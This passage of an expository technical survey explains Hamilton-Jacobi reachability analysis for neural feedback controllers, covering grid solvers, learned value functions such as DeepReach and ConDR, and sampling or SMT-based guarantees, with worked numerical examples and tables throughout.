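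The failure concerns states where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues say practitioners need not worry about it for now. It cannot arise when a network fixes the control and there is no disturbance, because each state then has a single possible velocity, which is a convex set. The set of possible velocities is also convex if the disturbance is a wind that can take any value in an interval and is added to the velocity.

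### Is the plant at fault, or the network?

The max over u in the Hamiltonian describes the best possible controller. The resulting tube contains the states from which no controller can guarantee safety. A trained network is seldom the best controller, so it may fail from many more states. To find those, the analyst removes the maximisation and uses the network's own control:

H = min over d of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d).

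Adding a wind d between −1 and 1 to the running example, so that ẋ = 0.5x + u + d, shows how much the two tubes can differ. The horizon is two seconds, and the control limits are [−8, 0] as before.

| Tube | No wind | Wind between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No controller can guarantee safety | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1.63] |
| The network can fail | [−1, 2.72] | [−1.63, 6.15] |

Without wind, every vehicle outside the obstacle can avoid it by leaving the control at zero and drifting away, so the network causes all the danger between 1 and 2.72. With wind, a vehicle at 1.5 is unsafe under any controller, because a wind of −1 outweighs the drift. A stronger motor that also pushes right could protect it. A vehicle at 4 is at risk only because of the network, so retraining could make it safe.

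The best controller's tube can also help an engineer safely use a network nobody has analysed. Outside the tube, the control that attains the maximum in H keeps the system safe against every allowed disturbance. An engineer can let the network act while V is well above zero and switch to that control as V approaches zero. In the example, this means setting the control to zero before a vehicle on the right gets as close as x = 2, where the strongest wind just balances the drift. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) proposes such a safety filter for robots driven by large learned models. The safety guarantee then depends on the plant's model and the disturbance limits, not on the network.

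The analysis treats the disturbance as an opponent that can react to the control's current input, but not to future ones. Mitchell and colleagues gave it this small advantage so that the theoretical tube includes every state that is dangerous for a controller reacting to the current state. This makes the analysis somewhat pessimistic. A constant but unknown quantity, such as a vehicle's mass, also counts as a disturbance, so the analysis lets it change at every instant.

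Mitchell and colleagues' main example has two aircraft in level flight, where one's turn rate is the control and the other's is the disturbance. They report a test of precomputed tubes on about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre in Oakland. The tubes caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, so treating the other pilot as hostile evidently made the predictions only slightly too cautious in these cases.

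### Solving the equation on a grid

The standard solver places a grid over the state space and stores V at each point. It starts from V = l and works backward in short time steps. At each step it estimates the slope of V from neighbouring points, computes H, and adds the step length times min(0, H) to V.

The running example without wind can be worked by hand on a grid with points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and time steps of half a second. At x = 2 the velocity is −1 and the slope of V is 1, so H = −1 and V falls from 1 to 0.5 in one step. The solver then finds the end of the tube by interpolating V linearly between the two grid points where its sign changes.

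| Horizon | V at 0 | V at 1 | V at 2 | V at 3 | Computed right end | True right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 s | −1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 1 s | −1 | −0.438 | 0.125 | 0.688 | 1.78 | 1.65 |

Even this coarse grid locates the boundary to within 13% of a cell's width, because V varies smoothly across the tube's edge. Practical solvers estimate the slopes from more neighbours and use more accurate time-stepping.

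The solver only runs the network once at each grid point and stores the control. The activation function therefore hardly matters, and neither does the number of neurons, which determines how hard a MILP is to solve. Bak and Tran's rounding has the same advantage, but there the real aircraft would also round its state, so the analysis matches the real controller. In Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the real network also acts between the grid points, where the solver has never run it.

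The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a system with four variables needs 10⁸ cells, or 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per cell, and one with six needs 10¹² cells, or 4 terabytes. Finer grids also need shorter time steps, because the state may not cross more than about one cell per step. Halving the cell width in three dimensions therefore requires eight times as many cells and twice as many steps.

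In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems with one to three variables interactively, but systems with four or five were slow. Graphics processors have since made small systems very fast to solve. On a workstation card, Weekly and Bayen solve the two-aircraft problem in 8.9 milliseconds on a grid of 51 points per variable. A pursuit problem with four variables takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. They note that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables and that they "only move the constants". With six variables and 51 points per variable, a single copy of V would need about 70 gigabytes of memory, and their card has 20.

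Bansal and colleagues describe a method for some larger systems that breaks the dynamics into overlapping subsystems, solves each on its own grid, and recombines the results, in some cases exactly. It has handled quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. A network controller usually prevents this decomposition, because a network that reads every state variable makes the subsystems depend on one another.

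### How accurate is the computed tube?

The two-aircraft problem has a known exact solution, so Mitchell and colleagues could compare their result with about 240,000 points on the true boundary. The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, ran similar tests on other problems with two and three variables, including sets with sharp corners.

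These errors are small, but the computed tube is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. The solver is designed to be as accurate as possible, and Mitchell and colleagues state that its error may have either sign. The hand calculation happened to err on the safe side. If it had given 1.5 as the right end, a vehicle starting at 1.6 would have been classified as safe but would have crashed. Widening the tube by one cell would have covered the errors in the two-aircraft test, but an error measured on one problem does not bound the error on another.

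A solver's numerical choices can change the size of the tube it computes. On the pursuit problem with four variables, Weekly and Bayen's tube was 7.1% to 7.5% smaller than the one from an established library. They traced the difference to how the two programs smooth V and how they extend it past the edge of the grid. When both programs handled these steps the same way, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. Neither original tube was a bound, so the comparison alone does not show which was more accurate.

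Some methods from viability theory, a related field, guarantee the direction of the error, but in 2005 they could locate the boundary only to within a cell. Hamilton-Jacobi solvers had no such guarantee at the time. So although V is proven to describe the tube exactly, the computed tube is an approximation whose error has no guaranteed direction.

### Finding the failures of a camera-based controller

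Because the solver needs only the control at each grid point, it can analyse controllers that take in whole images. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) applies it to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network reads a colour image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the distance from the centreline and the heading error. A simple formula turns these estimates into a turn rate. The unsafe set is every position ten metres or more from the centreline.

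Vincent and Schwager had replaced the camera in a similar system with a network that predicts the image. Chakraborty and Bansal instead used a flight simulator to draw the view from each point on a grid of about a million states, with 101 points along each of the three state variables, and recorded the resulting control. They solved the equation for this fixed controller. They also computed the tube for an aircraft that used the same steering formula but had perfect position information, so any extra unsafe states came from the vision network.

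Most of the extra states lay near the runway's edges, where an aircraft facing outward sees little of the runway. The tube was larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, although the perfect-vision tube was symmetric. The camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from that side.

One bulge in the tube, about 110 metres along the runway, was caused by a marking at the runway's side. In a simulation starting inside the bulge, the network mistook this marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied safely. At night the tube was smaller in that area because the network could no longer detect the marking, but larger near the left edge further along because it could no longer detect the centreline.

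The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent drawing images and running the network. Simulating a full path from each grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, at six seconds a path. The analysis is faster because the solver draws each image once and reuses it, while simulated paths keep needing new images. Random simulation was faster for finding a single example of the marking failure, taking 145 simulations on average, or about 15 minutes. But the tube shows where all such failures lie and how large each region is.

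Their second case was a wheeled robot with five state variables that steers through an office towards a goal. They computed the states from which it arrives without a collision, and counted all others as unsafe. The computation used a grid of about 24 million points and took 6.5 days, compared with an estimated 11,000 days for simulation. The robot clipped table corners, tried to pass through gaps narrower than itself and drove at a glass door. It also headed into one particular wall until they changed the wall's colour.

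Both tubes are based on simulated images, which may differ from those of a real camera. They are also computed only at grid points, which are 1.5 metres apart along the runway in the taxiing study, so they could miss a reflection that confuses the network only from a spot between those points. The method is therefore a systematic search for failures, and a region it marks as safe still needs other evidence.

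The tube can also supply training data. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) labels each simulated image "failure" if its state lies in the tube and "safe" if not, then trains a second network to recognise the failures and switch to a fallback controller. The study added time of day and cloud cover as two further dimensions. Computing V on a grid would have taken about 19 hours, so Chakraborty et al. trained a network to represent V instead, which took about 15 hours including the images.

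## Can a neural network learn the reachability value function, and how far can it be trusted?

A grid with 100 points per state variable needs 10¹⁸ cells for a system with nine variables. A neural network can represent the value function V in far less space. It takes a state and a time and outputs an approximate value, written Vθ below. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) introduced the method that much later work builds on. Its network has three layers of 512 neurons, or about half a million parameters, whether the system has three state variables or nine.

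### Training on the equation itself

A network usually learns from solved examples, but nobody has those for a nine-variable system. DeepReach trains on the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality instead. At a random state and time it computes Vθ and its slopes, then inserts them into the inequality's left-hand side:

R = min(∂Vθ/∂t + H, l − Vθ).

For the true V this quantity, called the residual, is zero. Its size therefore measures how badly Vθ breaks the inequality at that point. The training minimises

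loss = |Vθ(x, 0) − l(x)| + λ|R(x, t)|,

where the first term applies only to samples at the final time, t = 0, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is needed because useless functions can also have a zero residual. In the running example, Vθ = −1 everywhere gives R = 0, since a constant has no slope and l is never below −1, yet it marks every state as unsafe.

Training begins with samples only at t = 0, where V equals l. The range of sampled times then extends slowly backward, and the correct values spread backward with it, as they do in a grid solver.

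H depends on the slopes of Vθ, so the network has to approximate those accurately too. A ReLU network is poorly suited to this because its slope is constant on each linear piece. Bansal and Tomlin use sine activations instead, because the slope of a sine is also a smooth wave. When they replaced the sine with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid, the mean squared error was about ten times as large.

| System | State variables | Training time | Mean squared error against the exact solution |
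|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 16 h | 0.00019 |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 17 h | 0.00021 |
| Two aircraft fleeing a third | 9 | 20 h | no exact solution |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 h | no exact solution |

On the three-variable problem, the volume of the learned tube was off by 0.43%. A grid is still the better tool at that size, because Weekly and Bayen solve the two-aircraft problem in milliseconds.

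The training time hardly rises with the number of variables. Bansal and Tomlin explain that training effort depends on the complexity of the value function V, not the dimension of the state. Going from three to six variables is an easy test of this, because the two problems are the same game in different coordinates. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general.

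Earlier analyses of the three-aircraft problem computed a tube for each pair of aircraft and merged the results. This misses states where one aircraft can escape the pursuer only by turning into the other. DeepReach used a nine-variable model of all three aircraft and marked additional states as unsafe for this reason. In a simulation from one of these states, the pursuer forced the other two aircraft to collide. In another, which started just outside the unsafe region, they narrowly escaped.

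The method needs a formula for the best control and the worst disturbance at every sample, and *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) notes that existing neural methods typically assume one exists. In a neural feedback loop, the controller network supplies the control, so only the worst disturbance still needs a formula.

### What changed after DeepReach

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, blame part of DeepReach's loss of accuracy on harder systems on the boundary condition, which the training enforces only approximately. Their version builds it into the output:

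Vθ(x, t) = l(x) + |t| × N(x, t),

where N is the network. At t = 0 the second term vanishes, so the boundary condition holds exactly, and the loss no longer needs its first term or the weight λ.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, also subtract a term that is always positive, so that Vθ can never exceed l. Every state in the unsafe set is then marked unsafe, however badly the training goes. On the two-aircraft problem, adding this constraint to the version with the exact boundary condition raised the overlap between the learned and true tubes from 0.939 to 0.963, where 1 is a perfect match. They also used Vθ as a safety filter, and collisions from safe starting states fell from 4.6% to 1.9%.

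In systems with many variables, the residual alone can be too weak a signal to train on. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore adds approximate values from simulated trajectories. *MADR* (2025) extends this approach to adversarial disturbances and tests it on a quadrotor with 13 state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works in discrete time without using the slopes of V, and reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 variables.

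### Why a small loss proves nothing about safety

Suppose that training on the running example leaves Vθ 0.1 too high over a two-second horizon. The true tube is [−1, 2.72]. For positive x the learned value is 0.368x − 0.9, so the learned tube ends where this reaches zero, at 2.45. A vehicle that starts at 2.6 is outside the learned tube, but after two seconds it is at 0.96, inside the obstacle.

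The boundary moves by the error divided by the slope of V, so the right end moves by 0.1 / 0.368 = 0.27. Over four seconds the slope there is only 0.135, and the same error would move the right end by 0.74. The left end also moves, from −1 to −0.9, so the learned tube omits part of the obstacle. ConDR's construction prevents the error at the left end but not the one at the right.

A much smaller residual can cause such an error. Before the closest approach, the residual is the rate at which Vθ drifts along a path on which V is constant. A drift of 0.05 per second adds up to 0.1 in two seconds. The training loss is an average over random samples, so it can be tiny while the residual is large in a small region that a dangerous path crosses.

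*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that if the loss goes to zero, the network converges to V at every state. The theorem assumes the equation has a solution with a well-defined slope everywhere. Even the running example breaks this assumption, because V has a kink at x = 0. In practice, the loss also never reaches zero.

DeepReach's loss also treats overestimates and underestimates of V alike, although only an overestimate can make an unsafe state look safe. Givens and colleagues found that Vθ exceeded the true V at 34% of states on the three-variable aircraft problem and 53% on the six-variable one. Vθ marked 0.2% and 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, respectively. They trained for 15,000 rounds, compared with 110,000 in the original paper, so a longer run might do better.

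### Training the errors toward the safe side

ConDR changes the loss so that errors tend to enlarge the learned unsafe region. Consider a system with a fixed controller and no disturbance, and suppose Vθ never exceeds l and never decreases along a path. Then Vθ at the start is no higher than l at any point on the path, so it is no higher than the smallest l on the path, which is V. Every truly unsafe state therefore has Vθ ≤ 0.

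The first condition holds by construction. For the second, the loss penalises any path along which Vθ rises by less than a margin ε per second, where ε is usually 0.02. This penalty alone favours a network that classifies every state as unsafe, as happened when Givens and colleagues trained with no other term. A further term raises Vθ until one of the two conditions is only just satisfied.

This training aims for a function that lies below V by at most ε times the horizon. In the running example, a margin of 0.02 would move the right end of the tube from 2.72 to 2.83. The trained network only approximates that function, and it still violated the conditions at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and *MADR*.

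ConDR marked fewer than 0.1% of unsafe states as safe on both aircraft problems. As a safety filter on harder systems, it gave these collision rates:

| System | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperating vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The DeepReach filter barely helped the quadrotor. Nobody knows how many of these starting states any controller could have kept safe, because neither system has a reference solution.

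Part of ConDR's advantage over DeepReach can be gained without new training, by marking a state unsafe whenever Vθ is below a small positive threshold instead of zero. On the six-variable aircraft problem, Givens and colleagues raised this threshold for each method until the method missed under 1% of the unsafe states. The DeepReach and ConDR tubes then had almost the same volume.

### Correcting the tube by simulation

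*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses sampling to determine how far to raise the threshold. The ideal correction, δ, is the highest learned value of any state from which the system actually fails, so every state with Vθ > δ is safe. In the running example, where the error is 0.1, δ is 0.1, the learned value at x = −1 and x = 2.72, and the corrected tube is exact.

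Nobody can search all states for δ, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Draw N random states that the current threshold marks as safe.
2. Simulate the system from each one under the learned controller.
3. If any simulation fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and draw again.
4. Stop when all N simulations succeed.

In the running example, with states drawn from [−8, 8], about 3% of the states initially marked safe would fail. The worst of these failures would set the new threshold just under 0.1, and one or two more rounds should be enough.

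The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a theory of how far a solution that fits random samples also fits unseen cases. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the recovered safe set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶ the formula gives N = 75,683. The number of state variables does not appear in it, which is why the method scales.

Lin and Bansal tested the correction on a car with three state variables after cutting training from the usual 100,000 rounds to 8,000. The threshold rose to 0.37, more than the obstacle's radius of 0.25. Among a million new samples from the recovered safe set, three were unsafe. With full training, the threshold was −0.0016, so the correction slightly shrank the tube. On a nine-variable problem with three vehicles, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set.

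Much of that loss comes from applying one threshold everywhere, because a few bad states in one corner of the state space raise it for all the others. In the undertrained car example, the errors were concentrated around one heading. Lin and Bansal trained a small second network to predict where the failures were, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions, and corrected each group separately, which enlarged the safe set by 35%.

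Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, then allowed some simulations to fail. If k out of N fail, the guarantee holds for any ε and β that satisfy

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, with i running from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε, so a tiny value makes a rate that high implausible. In the three-vehicle problem, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations failed, an observed rate of 0.0198%. At 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ lowers this bound only to about 99.97%.

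With no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For the earlier values of ε and β, this needs 36,823 simulations, about half of what the 2022 bound required.

Tolerating failures can recover much more of the state space. On the same problem, the safe volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81 while the guaranteed share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal also derived the formula from conformal prediction and proved that the two approaches are equivalent. Conformal prediction is a standard technique that uses errors on held-out samples to draw conclusions about new ones.

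No threshold helps when the learned function is poor, as with a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, where not even a small set met a 99.99% requirement. Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting dangerous errors a thousand times as heavily as cautious ones, and obtained a safe volume of 0.19.

The statement applies to states drawn at random from the recovered set. With ε = 0.001, up to one state in a thousand may be unsafe, and the unsafe states may be clustered where the vehicle often goes. The simulations also include no disturbance, and both papers leave the worst-case disturbance to future work. Adding it is hard because a simulation would have to find the worst wind, not just a typical one.

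### Bounding the residual everywhere

A formal proof has to cover the states between the samples. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, do this by bounding the residual. They use the equivalent form of the equation, ∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0. If the boundary error is at most ε₁ and the residual at most ε₂ at every state and time, then

|Vθ − V| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂|t|.

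The drift argument applies again, now with a limit that holds on every path. In the running example, a residual of at most 0.05 and an exact boundary condition give an error of at most 0.1 after two seconds. The states with Vθ ≤ 0.1 therefore form an over-approximation of the tube, [−1, 2.72], and those with Vθ ≤ −0.1 form an under-approximation, [−0.8, 2.17].

The SMT solver dReal, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula, searches for a state and time where either error exceeds its limit. It handles sines and exponentials as well as polynomials. Because it works to a numerical tolerance, it may report a violation that doesn't exist, but if it finds no violation, there is none. If it reports one, training resumes with extra samples near that point, and the solver runs again.

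Solanki and colleagues applied this to a double integrator, computing its forward reachable set over one second from the same kind of equation. Their value network had one layer of 16 neurons.

| Total error bound | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 s | violation found |
| 0.27, after retraining | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 s | violation found |

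Further training could not reach the last bound. The final guarantee of 0.243 is loose for this problem, since raising the threshold in the initial set's definition, x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 ≤ 0, from 0 to 0.243 would enlarge the set's area by about half. The solver limits the size of the network, which may also limit how far the residual can fall.

ConDR has a one-sided version of the theorem. If Vθ never exceeds l and the residual raises it by at most δ per second, the states with Vθ ≤ δT, where T is the length of the horizon, contain the true tube. For systems with up to 13 variables, Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 samples. Their estimate bounds the residual on 99% of the sampled distribution, but the theorem requires the bound everywhere, because a path can pass through the remaining 1%. They therefore do not call the result a formal certificate.

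*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) requires the solver to prove only that a region lies inside the safe set and that the closed loop never leaves it, so Vθ need not be close to V. The method first fits a neural model to the closed loop from data, and a proof about that model does not automatically apply to the real system. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) also turns residual bounds into error bounds, but for equations without a time horizon, which do not describe a backward reachable tube.

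### Strength of guarantee against scale

| | Sampling (Lin and Bansal) | Certification (Solanki and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | at most a share ε of the recovered set is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β | the error bound holds at every state and time checked |
| Largest system | 9 state variables | 2 state variables |
| Value network | 3 layers of 512 neurons | 1 layer of 16 neurons |
| Effort | usually 3 or 4 rounds of 75,683 simulations | 23 to 92 minutes per proof |
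| Worst-case disturbance | not covered | covered by the theorem, absent from the example |

Certification gives the same kind of guarantee as the linear-programming methods, but so far only for much smaller networks and systems. Sampling handles the networks that people actually train, but leaves a small share ε of states that may be unsafe. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, so guaranteeing at most one unsafe state in a billion would take about 37 billion simulations without a failure.

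An analyst with a fixed controller and a known initial set can get the sampling guarantee without learning V, by drawing 36,823 starts from the initial set and simulating the loop from each. If none crashes, at most one start in a thousand is unsafe, with the same confidence as before. Learning V is worth the training time when the initial set keeps changing or the vehicle needs an onboard safety filter.

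## Does working backward avoid the growth of error in forward analysis?

Methods that bound whole sets of states include the small share of unsafe states that sampling can miss, but they usually enlarge their sets a little at every step. Over a long horizon, the excess can make a safe system look unsafe. Rober and colleagues present backward analysis as a way to avoid this problem in obstacle avoidance. It works in some systems, but in others the error grows much faster backward than forward.

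### A robot that can pass on either side

The clearest evidence for working backward comes from the ground robot in the first section, which Rober and colleagues simulated. Its state is its position (p_x, p_y), and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons chooses its velocity. The obstacle is a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. The network learned from 100,000 samples of a velocity field that splits to pass above and below the obstacle. At p_x = −5, the field moves the robot 0.6 to the right and nearly 0.5 vertically in each one-second step, upward if the robot is above the horizontal axis and downward if it is below.

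In one test, the robot starts in a square of side 1 centred at (−5, 1), entirely above the x-axis. All paths go over the obstacle and stay close together, and the forward method of Everett and colleagues proves them safe. Rober and colleagues then moved the square's centre down to (−5, 0), so that some paths go over the obstacle and others under it. The forward method encloses all the paths in a single convex set at each time step, so its sets now cover the obstacle too, and the proof fails.

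Working backward from the obstacle, HyBReach-LP with 12 guided cells computed sets that stayed near the obstacle and never touched the starting square, which proves safety. This took 2.0 seconds. The forward method took 0.5 seconds but could not prove safety. Rober and colleagues also trained a faulty network that drives the robot to the origin from some states. The backward sets for this network reached the starting square, so the method correctly failed to prove safety.

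The forward method could split the starting square and analyse the upper and lower parts separately. Rober and colleagues argue that the split would have to follow the boundary the network has learned exactly, and that such a split would be hard to find in practice. A cell that straddles the boundary contains starting points from both sides, so its convex forward set would cover the obstacle again.

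This answer is fully correct only for a controller that jumps from "up" to "down". A ReLU network is continuous, so in a thin strip around the boundary it outputs every sideways speed in between. A small enough cell inside the strip therefore has a small forward set. If the true paths keep some distance from the obstacle, finitely many cells are enough, and no cut has to follow the boundary exactly.

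The number of cells could still be large. If the sideways speed changes by 1 across a strip 0.01 wide, two neighbouring starting points in the strip end up about a hundred times further apart after a single step. The cells in the strip would then have to be at least a hundred times smaller than the clearance between the paths and the obstacle. Rober and colleagues report no experiment showing how many cells their robot would need.

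This failure also comes from using convex sets, not from working forward. Rober and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no forward method that handles the space between the two groups of paths. However, Vincent and Schwager's region-by-region search already stored forward sets as unions of polytopes, and a single hybrid zonotope can represent such a union. Zhang and Xu show the effect of allowing nonconvex sets on a recurrent network with ten hidden neurons that imitates a controlled double integrator. They computed its forward set at the fifth step with five caps on the number of binary variables, and the set shrank as the cap rose. With a cap of zero and a convex starting region, the set is convex, and each binary variable lets it bend or split.

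Backward analysis has the same weakness when different states lead to the same next state. With the doubled controller u = −2 max(0, x), the target [−1, −0.5] has predecessors in two intervals, [−2/3, −1/3] and [1, 2]. The smallest single interval containing both is [−2/3, 2]. It includes the vehicle's starting range, [0.2, 0.5], so the backward proof fails. The forward proof succeeds because one step takes the vehicle to [−0.25, −0.1], which does not overlap the target.

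### When one backward set covers every horizon

A forward computation usually proves safety only for the steps it has covered. If the first backprojection set lies inside the unsafe set A, a backward computation can stop early and still cover every horizon. Rober and colleagues prove that this also holds when the first set is an over-approximation.

The proof uses the fact that if one set lies inside another, its predecessors are also predecessors of the larger set. If the computed set P̄₁ lies inside A, then so does the true set P₁, because P₁ lies inside P̄₁. The predecessors of P₁ are then also predecessors of A, so P₂ lies inside P₁. Repeating the argument puts P₃ inside P₂, and so on, so all of these sets lie inside A. A system that starts outside A therefore never enters it.

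Rober and colleagues state the result for the computed sets, but their proof covers the true ones. Covering the true sets is enough for safety, but the computed sets could still extend beyond A, because CROWN chooses new lines for each domain and a smaller domain does not always give tighter bounds at every state.

In the running example with the control switched off, the set one step back is [−2/3, 2/3]. A method could overestimate this set by up to 1/3 at each end and the result would still lie inside the obstacle [−1, 1]. A single rough computation would therefore prove that no vehicle starting outside the obstacle ever enters it.

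With the network switched on, the right end moves from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, so the first set does not lie inside the obstacle. A more general form of the theorem covers this case. If a set lies inside any earlier one, the sets from the earlier one to the later one together contain everything further back. The third set is [−8/27, 8], and the fourth, limited to the operating region, is [−16/81, 8]. The fourth lies inside the third, so the analyst can stop there.

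Rober and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that an empty backprojection set also ends the computation, because if no state leads to the obstacle in one step, none leads to it in two or more.

For the six-variable quadrotor, the containment argument extends the proof beyond the planned six steps. But the target limits both the position and the speed along each axis, which can be at most 1. The result therefore only rules out entering the obstacle at those speeds, and a quadrotor that crossed it at a speed of 2 would not count as unsafe. Ruling out every collision requires a target that includes all the speeds the vehicle can reach.

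Similarly, if a forward set lies inside an earlier one, all later forward sets lie inside the sets already computed. In the running example, vehicles that start in [0, 6] move into [0, 3], so they never leave [0, 6]. Forward containment tends to occur when paths draw together, and backward containment when a controller pushes paths away from the obstacle.

### What contracts forward expands backward

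Where a closed loop contracts, neighbouring trajectories move closer together. A backward step reverses this motion, so they move apart and any error in the set grows.

Suppose a method adds an error ε at each end of an interval at every step. A forward step multiplies the accumulated error by the slope of the loop and then adds another ε. On the right of the running example the slope is 0.5, so the forward error is ε, 1.5ε and 1.75ε after the first three steps and approaches 2ε. A backward step divides by the slope instead, so the error grows from ε to 3ε to 7ε and reaches 1,023ε after ten steps.

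On the left, the slope is 1.5 and the comparison reverses. The forward error reaches about 113ε after ten steps, while the backward error levels off at 3ε. The table shows results for an interval with initial length 1 and does not account for the operating region.

| Slope and direction | Error at one end after ten steps | True length after ten steps | Error divided by true length |
|---|---|---|---|
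| 0.5, forward | 2.0ε | 0.00098 | 2,046ε |
| 0.5, backward | 1,023ε | 1,024 | 1.0ε |
| 1.5, forward | 113ε | 57.7 | 2.0ε |
| 1.5, backward | 2.9ε | 0.017 | 170ε |

The last column reverses the ranking. With ε = 0.01, the backward error of 1,023ε is about 1% of the true set's length at each end, because that set has grown to a length of 1,024. The forward error under the same slope is only 0.02, but that is about 20 times the length of the true set, which has almost shrunk to a point.

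A safety proof depends on whether the error is larger than the gap between the two sets, which neither column quite measures. A backward step stretches that gap along with the error. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a vehicle starts at 4.4. After two steps it is at 1.1, just outside the obstacle. The forward method computes [2.1, 2.3] and then [0.95, 1.25], which overlaps the obstacle, so the proof fails. The backward method moves the right end of the obstacle to 2.1 and then to 4.3, which is short of 4.4, so the proof succeeds.

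With the same ε in both directions, the backward method is therefore slightly better where the loop contracts and slightly worse where it expands. The two errors differ by a single factor of the slope, because the error that the forward method adds after the last step never passes through the loop, while every error in the backward set lies at an earlier state and must still pass through it.

This balance holds because the example has one state variable, so error and gap stretch in the same direction. With several variables and boxes, the error can grow in directions where the gap does not. Suppose the loop

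a⁺ = 0.55a − 0.45b, b⁺ = −0.45a + 0.55b

has the obstacle [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Each step shrinks the sum a + b to a tenth and leaves the difference a − b unchanged. A vehicle that starts in the square [4, 6] × [−6, −4] stays in it. The forward method, with a box at every step, returns exactly this square each time and proves safety for any horizon.

One step back from the obstacle, the true set is a thin diagonal strip with corners at (10, 10), (1, −1), (−10, −10) and (−1, 1). The smallest box around it, [−10, 10] × [−10, 10], has ten times the area and contains the whole starting square, so the backward proof fails at the first step. Another step back makes the box ten times wider in each direction, with 100 times the area of the true set. A symbolic method would not help, because even the tightest box around the true set is this large. Polytopes with sloping sides, such as those DRIP uses,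 would fit the strip.

The comparison also assumes that both directions add the same ε. This is rarely true for a neural controller, because a relaxation's error depends on the region it covers. For vehicles that start in [5, 6], the neuron stays active over the first two steps, so the forward method makes no error. BReach-LP had to bound the neuron over regions where it can switch, and failed to prove the same vehicles safe. If the robot could start anywhere in a large building with one small obstacle, the forward method would have to bound the network over the whole floor, while the backward method would only have to bound it over the states near the obstacle.

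Limits on the state reduce backward error further. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the right end of the computed set would be 8.7 after three steps. The operating region cuts it to the exact value, 8, and does the same at every later step. For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues build such limits into the dynamics by clipping, so that a vehicle at its top speed cannot accelerate further. They do not clip linear plants, because clipping would make the dynamics nonlinear. For linear plants, the operating region is therefore an assumption that the analyst has to justify.

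### Mitchell's comparison

Mitchell's comparison covers forward and backward reachable sets and tubes, each with an input chosen either to make the system unsafe or to keep it safe.

When the input is adversarial, all four constructs are valid. This case includes neural feedback loops, because the network determines the control and only a disturbance remains free. The analyst can therefore choose between forward and backward analysis based only on accuracy and computing time.

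When the input is chosen to keep the system safe, three of the four can fail. In one of Mitchell's examples, the controller moves a point left at a speed between 1 and 3. The point starts in [1, 2] and must pass through the unsafe interval [−1, 0]. The backward set for time t contains the starting points that are in the unsafe interval at exactly time t, whatever speed the controller chooses. This set is [3t − 1, t], which is empty after half a second and never reaches [1, 2], so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly call the system safe. The backward tube is [−1, t], which reaches [1, 2] after one second and correctly shows that the system is unsafe.

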